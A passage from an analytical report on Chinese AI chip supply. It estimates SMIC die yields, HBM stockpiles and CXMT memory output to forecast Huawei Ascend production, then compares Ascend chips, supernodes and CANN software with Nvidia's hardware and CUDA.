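SMIC gets around this by printing a layer in several rounds. It can print every other line, etch the result, then print the missing lines in the gaps. Each round adds steps, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin a die. If every extra step spoils 1 per cent of the dies, 30 extra steps spoil about 26 per cent. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers also take longer to become packaged Ascends, about eight months against three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts in June 2026 would not add to output until 2027.

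### From wafers to good dies

The number of dies on a wafer of diameter *d*, when each die has area *S*, is about

πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second removes the incomplete dies around the edge. Wafers are 300 millimetres across. Epoch AI gives the 910C's dies an area of about 665 square millimetres each, and those of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, about 400:

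910C: 106.3 − 25.8 ≈ 80 dies per wafer

950: 176.7 − 33.3 ≈ 143 dies per wafer

The yield is the share of these dies that work. Mizuho Securities estimated a yield of about 30 per cent for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Morgan Stanley expected the same for SMIC's AI chips, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026), a news summary, gives a more recent range of 20 to 40 per cent but does not name its source. At a 30 per cent yield, a wafer produces 24 working 910C dies.

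Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random with density *D*, the yield for a die of area *S* is about e^(−D×S). A yield of 30 per cent at 665 square millimetres implies 48 per cent at 400, so the smaller design would raise the number of good dies per wafer from 24 to 69. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. But SMIC makes the 950's dies on a newer process, N+3, which has also had yield problems. It is safer to assume 30 per cent for the 950 too, which gives 43 good dies per wafer.

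Sohail, in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, reports a tipster's claim that other observers dispute. Even if the claim is true, it may refer to phone processors, which are much smaller than AI chips. By the same formula, a yield of 65 per cent on a phone die of 137 square millimetres corresponds to 28 per cent on a 950 die and 12 per cent on a 910C die.

### How many wafers Huawei gets

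Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 of these wafers a month. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported that China was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

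Part of the difference between the capacity and output figures may be that factories finish fewer wafers than their installed machines could process. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, excerpted on SemiWiki, gives an even larger figure of 85,000 wafers a month. That is how many SMIC's lithography machines could handle, including 14-nanometre wafers, which are no use for Ascend chips.

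Huawei's AI chips share the available wafers with its phone processors and with chips from other AI chip designers such as Cambricon, which wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026. Cambricon's yield on its largest dies was only about 20 per cent, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* (Tom's Hardware). Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers of AI chips a month in 2025, mainly Ascends.

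### The dies that TSMC made

Until recently Huawei also had a large stock of dies from Taiwan. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, the single-die chip that preceded the 910C. TSMC had officially made these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 restrictions took effect.

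American officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910 dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. IFP's *The H20 Problem* gives over 3 million, but that figure covers Chinese AI chips in general. These counts can be checked against Epoch AI's estimate that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million. If TSMC charged about $10,000 a wafer, that would have bought 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. A count of 2.9 million would then mean a yield of 72 per cent, and 2 million would mean 50 per cent. The higher count is more plausible because a 50 per cent yield would be poor for TSMC.

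In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on its Entity List and told foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it. TSMC says it followed all the rules, but it was still under investigation that July and could face a fine of more than $1 billion (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*).

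Huawei could have used this stock to make nearly all its Ascends in 2024 and 2025 without SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Together these need about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if one package in five fails. Huawei did use some SMIC dies, but the 2025 shipments are poor evidence of how many dies SMIC can make.

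### The memory stockpile

On 2 December 2024 BIS announced its controls on HBM and required full compliance by 31 December. The media had predicted the rule for months. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. Selling HBM to most Chinese companies was still legal, but the analysts say that Samsung's customers passed the stacks on to Huawei, which the older restrictions on Huawei may have forbidden.

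Thirteen million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if nothing is wasted. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of packages survive assembly. CSIS's industry sources put the survival rate at about 75 per cent. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei received 10.4 million stacks, used or spoiled about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, and had enough left for 280,000 more 910Cs.

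Smuggling adds to the stockpile, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative". It rests on unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which Patel and colleagues accuse of supplying China with non-functional chips that contained HBM. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the two companies' trade had stopped. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing an investigation by *The Information*, describes a continuing trade through Hong Kong that uses decoy processors. It also reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, which suggests that Huawei doesn't have enough.

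### What Chinese memory makers can add

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, is now trying to replace the foreign HBM. To make a stack, it thins eight DRAM dies, piles them on a base die and connects them vertically. A single bad die or bond can spoil the whole stack. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70 per cent of the stacks survive assembly:

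0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

CXMT is expected to be making HBM on 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and on 55,000 by the end of 2027. These are year-end rates, so multiplying 30,000 by twelve would greatly overstate production in 2026. Epoch AI also allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip, so its 2026 estimate counts the about 100,000 wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026.

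If an HBM die measures about 120 square millimetres, a wafer holds 528. With the yields above, that gives 16 finished stacks per wafer, or 1.6 million stacks in total. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM, plus everything from a smaller maker, XMC, which produces a tenth as much. Huawei then has about 1.36 million stacks. They would go into the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory, which has four stacks:

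1.36 million ÷ 4 × 0.8 ≈ 270,000 chips

Epoch AI's own model gives 240,000 chips. The same calculation for 2027, with about 385,000 wafers and 70 per cent of CXMT's output going to Huawei, gives about 1 million.

CXMT has a commercial reason to expand HBM production more slowly. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary DRAM is currently more profitable than CXMT's HBM and yields more than three times as much memory per wafer. CXMT's share prospectus does not mention HBM. The forecast for 2027 assumes that the government will press CXMT, in which state funds hold a large stake, to make more HBM than it otherwise would.

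*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in February 2027 Huawei will present a custom design with twice as many data connections as the current international standard. A conference paper can show that the design is good, but not that a factory can make it in the millions.

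### Which input runs out first

The table compares how many chips each input would allow. For 2026 and 2027, the lower die figure assumes Huawei gets 10,000 wafers a month, half of *Nikkei*'s total, and the higher one assumes it gets the 20,000 that SemiAnalysis thought it could need. All figures assume that 30 per cent of dies are usable and that 80 per cent of those survive packaging.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
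|---|---|---|---|
| Chip assumed for the die count | 910C | 950 | 950 |
| Chips the dies allow | 1.7 million | 2.1–4.1 million | 2.1–4.1 million |
| Chips the HBM allows | 1.0 million | 0.75 million | 1.0 million |
| Extra chips with slower memory | – | 0.75 million | not known |

The 2025 die figure combines 2 million dies from SMIC with about 2.3 million that TSMC had made and Huawei had not yet used. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarcer than dies, but it wasn't quite the limit, because Huawei made only about 800,000 Ascend chips and carried some HBM into 2026. Huawei may have been saving it for 2026 production, or packaging capacity may have limited output. There isn't enough public data on Chinese packaging capacity to tell.

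In 2026 memory is clearly the limit. Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 HBM-based chips consists of 430,000 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled stacks, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. Huawei also makes 750,000 of another version of the 950, the 950PR, which seems to use a slower memory, like that in phones, that CXMT can make in plenty. The total of 1.5 million chips needs about 7,500 wafers a month at a 30 per cent yield, or about 11,000 at 20 per cent. Both are well under 20,000, so memory remains the limit even if *Nikkei*'s low figure is right.

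By 2027 the foreign stockpile should be gone. The table's figure of 1 million also assumes that Huawei keeps making 950DTs with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Its next chip, the 960DT, has 288 gigabytes, so the same memory supply would be enough for only about 330,000. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950 on the same SMIC process, so it probably needs about twice as much silicon. That would halve the die figures to between 1 and 2.1 million, still several times the number of chips the memory supply would be enough for. If CXMT doubled its HBM yield to 50 per cent while SMIC's expansion stalled, the gap between the memory and die figures would be much smaller.

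### Manufacturing equipment

SMIC and CXMT can expand because Chinese companies bought many foreign machines before export controls blocked the sales. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers from its equipment controls and expects their governments to pass matching ones. Patel and colleagues say that those governments often take six months to do so or never do, and that Chinese buyers use the gap to order years' worth of machines. These purchases are legal. CXMT stockpiled in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, but it had still not been listed by September 2025.

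Huawei, which bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024 and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. The same analysts suspect that Chinese companies diverted more than $30 billion worth of imported equipment to factories other than the declared ones, but they call this only "possible". Diversion is not always necessary, because ASML is still allowed to sell China the NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre-class chips, and deliver it to some of SMIC's sites.

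SMIC has also moved beyond its original 7-nanometre process. TechInsights reports in *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* that it found SMIC's newer N+3 process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights sells such analyses, but a competitor could repeat the physical measurements behind them. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's N3P process, and SMIC's next step will raise that density by only about 20 per cent. Hart cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that SMIC's yield will reach 50 per cent by 2030.

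A Chinese EUV machine would remove much of the need for repeated exposures. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target was working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to matter until after 2030. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave President Xi a more optimistic picture in February 2025, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. The network depends on Xi's support, so Ren had a reason to sound optimistic.

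Huawei also plans to stack one layer of compute circuits on top of another, which would fit more transistors into a package without finer lithography. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. American controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, earned about 45 per cent of its revenue in China by the end of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of that year.

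### Why forecasts for 2026 differ

Published forecasts of Ascend output in 2026 range from 250,000 to more than 5 million. ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* gives one in the middle, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources on Huawei's plans. Another comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

| Forecast | Ascends in 2026 | Basis |
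|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, low case | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| ComSoc Techblog | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole line | Huawei's reported plans |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All memory, including smuggled HBM and slower types |
| CFR | 2 million | A deliberately generous assumption |
| Patel and colleagues, high case | Over 5 million | As much HBM as the dies could use |

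The lowest and highest figures come from the same SemiAnalysis article and differ only in the supply of memory. SemiAnalysis favours tighter HBM controls, and the contrast supports its case. The low case leaves out the stockpile, which SemiAnalysis expected to run out by the end of 2025. It also leaves out chips with slower memory, which SemiAnalysis considered unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei built one, the 950PR, for the part of inference where memory speed matters least.

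Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies is enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each, so a headline that calls the dies "chips" doubles the output. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a figure of more than 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026, if half of SMIC's advanced capacity goes to Ascend and yields are below 50 per cent. At 60,000 wafers a month, half of that capacity is 90,000 wafers a quarter, which would give 3.6 million dies of the 910C's size at a yield of 50 per cent. The figure can therefore be right only for smaller dies, such as the 950's.

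CFR argues for keeping the controls, so it chose high numbers to show that Huawei would still fall far short of Nvidia. It described its figure of 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had already published almost the same number, and Epoch AI has since arrived at it too. CFR's figure of 2 million for 2026 therefore looks less extreme than CFR intended. Nvidia has the opposite interest. Its chief executive was also arguing for permission to sell in China when he said in 2025 that the country was "very, very close" behind.

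Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million is the best supported of these because it accounts for each source of memory separately, but it may be too high. It includes 320,000 950DTs, which Chinese brokers cited in CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) expect to ship in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Brokers usually have reason to be optimistic about Chinese technology shares, so their report of a late start deserves some weight. They attribute it to a shortage of capacity rather than weak demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with orders.

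If all the 950DTs are delayed until 2027, output for 2026 falls to about 1.2 million chips. Their combined computing power would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents, down from Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. Epoch AI assumes that other Chinese designers supply about a fifth of domestic computing power, which brings the national total to between 900,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Once 950DTs are on sale, a teardown could show whether their memory comes from CXMT or from Korea.

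## How well Chinese chips replace Nvidia's

A Huawei Ascend may replace an Nvidia chip well in one job and poorly in another. Running a finished model depends mostly on memory, while training depends more on arithmetic and the links between chips. Both depend on software. Headline comparisons usually give only peak speed.

### The speed of one chip

Most of the Huawei figures below come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen. He said that 384 Ascend 910Cs together perform 300 quadrillion operations a second, or about 781 trillion each. These are 16-bit operations, so multiplying 781 by 16 gives the 910C a TPP of about 12,500.

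| Chip | Status | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | In use | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | In use | 15,832 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | In use | 60,000 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | In use | 12,500 | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | In use | 8,000 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Announced for late 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 |
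| Ascend 960 | Announced for 2027 | 16,000 | 1.0 | 288 | 9.6 |

These figures are all manufacturers' specifications, not independent measurements. Customers can test the figures for chips already in use, but the last two rows are promises. One of these is already in doubt, because Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second for the 960, while Xu promised double the 950's bandwidth, which would be 8 terabytes a second.

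Huawei's Ascend 950 has smaller dies than the 910C it succeeds and is slower when measured by total processing performance (TPP). But it supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C doesn't, and many developers now use these shorter formats to run their models faster. The new formats don't help developers who need 16-bit arithmetic.

The size of Nvidia's lead also depends on the bit length. In 4-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI puts the B300's performance at 6.75 times that of Huawei's Ascend 950. In 8-bit arithmetic, the ratio is about 5. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to raise the 4-bit ratio to about 17.5 in 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to come near the B200, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024. That would leave Huawei about four years behind.

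### Why the gap is smaller for running models

Nvidia's B300 has almost 5 times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's 910C but only 2.5 times the memory bandwidth. The TPP ratio compares the B300's 4-bit speed with the 910C's 16-bit speed. When both chips use 16-bit arithmetic, the B300 is about 3.2 times as fast. The more calculations a chip does with each number it reads from memory, the more arithmetic speed matters relative to bandwidth.

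When a chip generates an answer for one user, it spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, so the B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the 910C. During training, the chip uses each parameter for thousands of tokens at once, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic, and the B300 approaches 3.2 times the 910C's speed with 16-bit numbers. The B300 is about 6 times as fast if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers on it, because the 910C has to use 16-bit ones.

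Based on its specifications, the 910C is limited by memory bandwidth when it processes fewer than about 244 tokens at once, and by arithmetic speed above that. The chip can do about 244 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (781 ÷ 3.2). A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs about two operations per token, or one operation per byte for each token.

Running a model also involves an arithmetic-heavy stage, called prefill, in which the chip can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together before the model generates an answer. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for training and for decode, the stage that generates the answer. The split lets Huawei save its scarce fast memory for the chips that benefit most.

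Measured results support the theory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's own system, reports that each 910C produced 1,943 tokens a second when writing answers with DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek had reported about 1,850 for each of its H800s. The two chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth, although the H800 is about a quarter faster at 16-bit arithmetic. Each company was reporting on its own system, under somewhat different conditions, so the figures show rough parity rather than a Huawei lead.

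Memory capacity sets the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least four B300s, eight 910Cs or eleven H20s. These minimums don't leave much room for users' conversations. Epoch AI expects the first 950DTs to have 96 gigabytes each instead of the advertised 144, in which case the model would need eleven of them too.

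Price can also change the result. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which would make them equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the assumed price was the old one, the 950DT now costs $32,000, and the B300 gives 60 per cent more bandwidth per dollar. However, a Chinese company that can't legally import a B300 may not be able to get one at $40,000.

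### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. In an ordinary cluster, very fast links join only the eight chips inside each server, and a slower network joins the servers. Chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, so they often sit idle waiting for data from another server. A "supernode" extends the fast links to many more chips, which can then work almost like one large processor.

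The CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, using optical cables between racks. Each chip can send 0.4 terabytes a second to any other, even when all of them send at once. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack, and each can send 0.9 terabytes a second. Between Nvidia racks, the speed drops to about 0.1 terabytes a second for each chip.

Large supernodes suit mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. If the operator spreads the experts over hundreds of chips, each chip stores and reads fewer parameters. The messages between the chips are frequent but very small, so the lower bandwidth of Huawei's links matters less.

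The following comparison uses Nvidia's NVL72 rack with B300 chips. The power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates from 2025, and the Nvidia figure is for the earlier B200 version of the rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | One NVL72 rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (quadrillion operations/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 21 | 2.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
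| Power (kW) | about 560 | about 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's system leads on every performance measure here, but it has more than five times as many chips. It also loses its lead in speed if the developer uses 4-bit arithmetic, in which the Nvidia rack performs about 1,080 quadrillion operations a second.

Matching the CloudMatrix in 16-bit speed would take 1.67 Nvidia racks, or about 120 chips. Chips in both systems use eight stacks of HBM each, so the Nvidia version needs about 960 stacks and the Huawei version 3,072. The B300's stacks are larger, but Huawei still needs about 40 per cent more memory in gigabytes. This is a serious disadvantage for Huawei, because its output depends on scarce HBM. Joining chips helps Huawei make better use of its supply but doesn't increase it.

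The same caution applies to Huawei's claims about the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which is meant to connect up to 8,192 950DT chips. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack. By that figure, seven of those racks would match Huawei's system, which fills 160 cabinets.

At that size, Huawei also can't connect every chip to every other at full speed. Its design has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the system. The advertised link speed is how fast a chip can send data into the network, but traffic to a distant chip may be slowed by shared connections. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the speed between distant parts of the system, which a buyer would need to judge how well the system trains a large model.

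### Electricity and failures

On the figures above, the CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as the Nvidia rack. For the same 16-bit speed, it draws about 320 kilowatts more. At an assumed 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, that extra electricity costs just under $200,000 a year. If the chips cost $20,000 each, 384 of them cost $7.7 million, so the extra electricity costs 2 to 3 per cent of the chips' price each year. Most Chinese developers can afford that, provided their data centre has a large enough grid connection.

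Failures are a bigger problem in large systems. Nvidia connects the chips inside its rack with copper cable, which is cheap and reliable but works only over short distances. Huawei needs optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that Huawei's planned Atlas 960 system would need 48,000 ordinary modules. If 1 per cent of them failed in a year, there would be more than one failure a day, and a single lost connection can stop a training run.

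Huawei has two remedies. It says its links detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, before the fault disrupts the running program. For the Atlas 960, it will also replace the 48,000 modules with 5,500 larger optical units placed close to the chips. Huawei expects this to save more than 550 kilowatts, double the time between failures and keep the system available 99.8 per cent of the time, which still allows about 17 hours of downtime a year. No customer has yet run the system, which goes on sale in the second half of 2027.

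### CUDA and CANN

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is the software between a developer's program and the GPU. It includes a programming language, a compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines called kernels. One kernel might multiply two tables of numbers, and another might exchange results between chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018.

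Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free framework that calls the kernels for them. Huawei supplies an adapter, so moving a standard PyTorch program to an Ascend can take only a few changed lines. The move takes more work if a developer has written its own kernels to get more speed out of Nvidia chips, because engineers have to rewrite them for the Ascend. They then compare the results on both chips, since small differences in rounding can build up over weeks of training. Finally, they have to divide the model among the chips again, because the Ascend's memory and the links between chips are different.

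Porting is much easier for running a popular model than for training a new one. Engineers can port a finished model once and use the result on thousands of chips. During training, researchers keep changing the model, and each change may need a kernel that exists for Nvidia's CUDA but not for Huawei's CANN.

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 partly to make CUDA programs easier to adapt. Earlier Ascends applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, which saves silicon but is awkward when the data is scattered. The 950 can also run many small threads, each with its own data, as Nvidia's GPUs do. It can fetch as little as 128 bytes at a time, while older Ascends had to fetch 512. The 950 still can't run CUDA programs directly, but programmers will have less to redesign.

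Huawei is also opening its CANN software to outsiders. In 2025 it promised to publish CANN's kernels by September and other core components in December. Publishing the kernels lets a laboratory fix a faulty one itself instead of waiting for Huawei. Xu promised to open the compiler's interfaces, but not its source code. Huawei also promised outside developers 1,500 quadrillion operations a second of computing power each year, equal to five CloudMatrix systems.

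Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive this way, because Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and have a strong reason to improve the software. For now, it considers CANN years behind CUDA.

### Training runs on Chinese chips

Developers have trained several substantial models on Chinese chips:

| Model | Chips | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image, from Zhipu (January 2026) | Huawei Ascend | Complete training of an image generator with about 16 billion parameters |
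| RoboBrain 2.5, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (January 2026) | About 1,000 Moore Threads S5000s | Training error within 1 per cent of a run on Nvidia chips |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, from Huawei (2025) | About 6,000 Ascends | 718 billion parameters; 30 per cent of peak speed |
| Pangu Ultra, from Huawei (2025) | 8,192 Ascends | 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens |
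| R2, from DeepSeek (2025) | Huawei Ascend | No completed run; DeepSeek went back to Nvidia |

The Pangu models are the best evidence that Ascends can train large language models. But Huawei made the chips, the software and the models, so its engineers could change any of the three when something went wrong. DeepSeek is a better test of what an outside customer can do. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train R2 on Ascends, but they still couldn't complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. This was before the Ascend 950 came out and Huawei opened up CANN, so DeepSeek might do better today.

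The two 2026 successes involve much smaller models than those that lead the language benchmarks. Their developers also had reason to publicise a success with domestic chips, while laboratories have little reason to announce failures, so published runs make the chips look more reliable than they are.

The Straits Times reports that, as of September 2026, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories were still training largely on Nvidia chips but running more of their finished models on domestic ones. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would equal about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 190,000 in memory bandwidth, which explains why DeepSeek wants them for running models.

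Headlines about a laboratory "switching to Huawei" often do not distinguish these uses. "Trained on Ascend" can also mean that a developer did the long initial training on Nvidia chips and used Ascends only for the final adjustments. A report counts as evidence that a Chinese chip can replace Nvidia's only if it identifies the stage of training, the number of chips and how long the run took.

### The other Chinese designers

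Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, but several others sell them or make them for their own use. The companies publish different specifications under different conditions, so a ranking by speed would be unreliable.

| Designer | Main AI chip | Software | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | Its own, called NeuWare | Specialised AI chips for internet companies |
| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 | MUSA, modelled on CUDA | Also makes graphics cards for PCs |
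| MetaX | Xiyun C500 and C600 | MXMACA, designed to ease porting from CUDA | Founded by former AMD engineers |
| Biren | BR100 series | Its own, called BIRENSUPA | Designed its first chip for TSMC, then lost access to it |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu 810E | Its own, with support for common frameworks | Used in Alibaba's cloud and sold to others; 96 GB of memory |
| Baidu | Kunlun P800 | Its own, with support for common frameworks | Baidu has announced a 30,000-chip cluster |

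Moore Threads and MetaX build chips that work much like Nvidia's, which should make it easier to port Nvidia software to them. Alibaba and Baidu write many of the programs that their chips run, so they can design each to suit the other. But a chip that works well for Baidu's search engine may still be difficult for an outside laboratory to use.

Most of these companies compete with Huawei for the same HBM, and many are also copying its approach to clusters. At a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, almost every major computing vendor showed a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Sugon, a supercomputer maker, presented what it called China's first domestic cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The exhibit was a wall of racks, which isn't evidence that anyone has run one job on 100,000 of the chips.

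### Huawei's September 2026 announcements

On 17 September Huawei brought its timetable forward. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that the 960DT chip, for training and decode, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The complete system, the Atlas 960, moves forward by at most one quarter. Huawei will sell an air-cooled version from the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled version from the fourth, the original date. Peddie cautions that some of the new figures still need to be confirmed by a datasheet.

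Huawei also shrank the system from the 15,488 chips it promised in 2025 to 4,096 in the version it presented. Experts cited in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, blame shortages of production capacity and HBM. The smaller system performs about 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), from the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы. Huawei had promised the same speed from the full Atlas 950 a year earlier, and 30 quintillion from the Atlas 960.

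A shortage of parts is a plausible explanation, but Huawei could have responded to one by building fewer systems of the original size. The difficulty of connecting 15,488 chips reliably and customers' preference for smaller units may also have contributed. The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the advertised maximum.

The Russian report also cites experts who suspect that Huawei understates its chips' performance to stay below American export thresholds. This is unlikely, because the 950's official TPP of 8,000 is well above the 4,800 threshold, and suppliers need a licence to deal with Huawei regardless of how its chips perform.

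To support its case for supernodes, Huawei simulated a cluster of 100,000 chips. Utilisation (the share of peak speed that does useful work) was 2.75 times as high with supernodes of about 4,000 chips each as with eight-chip servers. Huawei said that communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in ordinary clusters, but eliminating a 40 per cent delay would raise utilisation to only 1.67 times its original level. Communication would have to take up at least 64 per cent of training time for its removal alone to produce the 2.75-fold gain. The simulation is also of little use for comparing supernodes with Nvidia's current systems, which join 72 chips.

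董 says that customers have installed more than 1,000 Huawei supernodes with 950s, but 杨 and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) report that those supernodes contain 910Cs. The 910C is far more likely. A thousand systems with 384 910Cs each need 384,000 chips, well within the estimates of Huawei's output. A thousand 950 systems of the size shown in July would need over a million 950s, about as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

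Xu admitted in September that Huawei couldn't meet demand even within China, and so had little ability to expand abroad. The 60 per cent price rise supports this, because a company with unsold chips would struggle to raise prices that much. But strong demand doesn't prove that customers consider the Ascend as good as an Nvidia chip, since the American and Chinese governments both limit their access to Nvidia's.

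Supply also limits what the new systems can do. Huawei says the Atlas 960 can handle models of up to 10 trillion parameters, as Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, reports. Such a model would fit in its memory, but training it is another matter. Suppose that the model uses 500 billion of its parameters for each token and learns from 50 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token:

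6 × 500 billion × 50 trillion = 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

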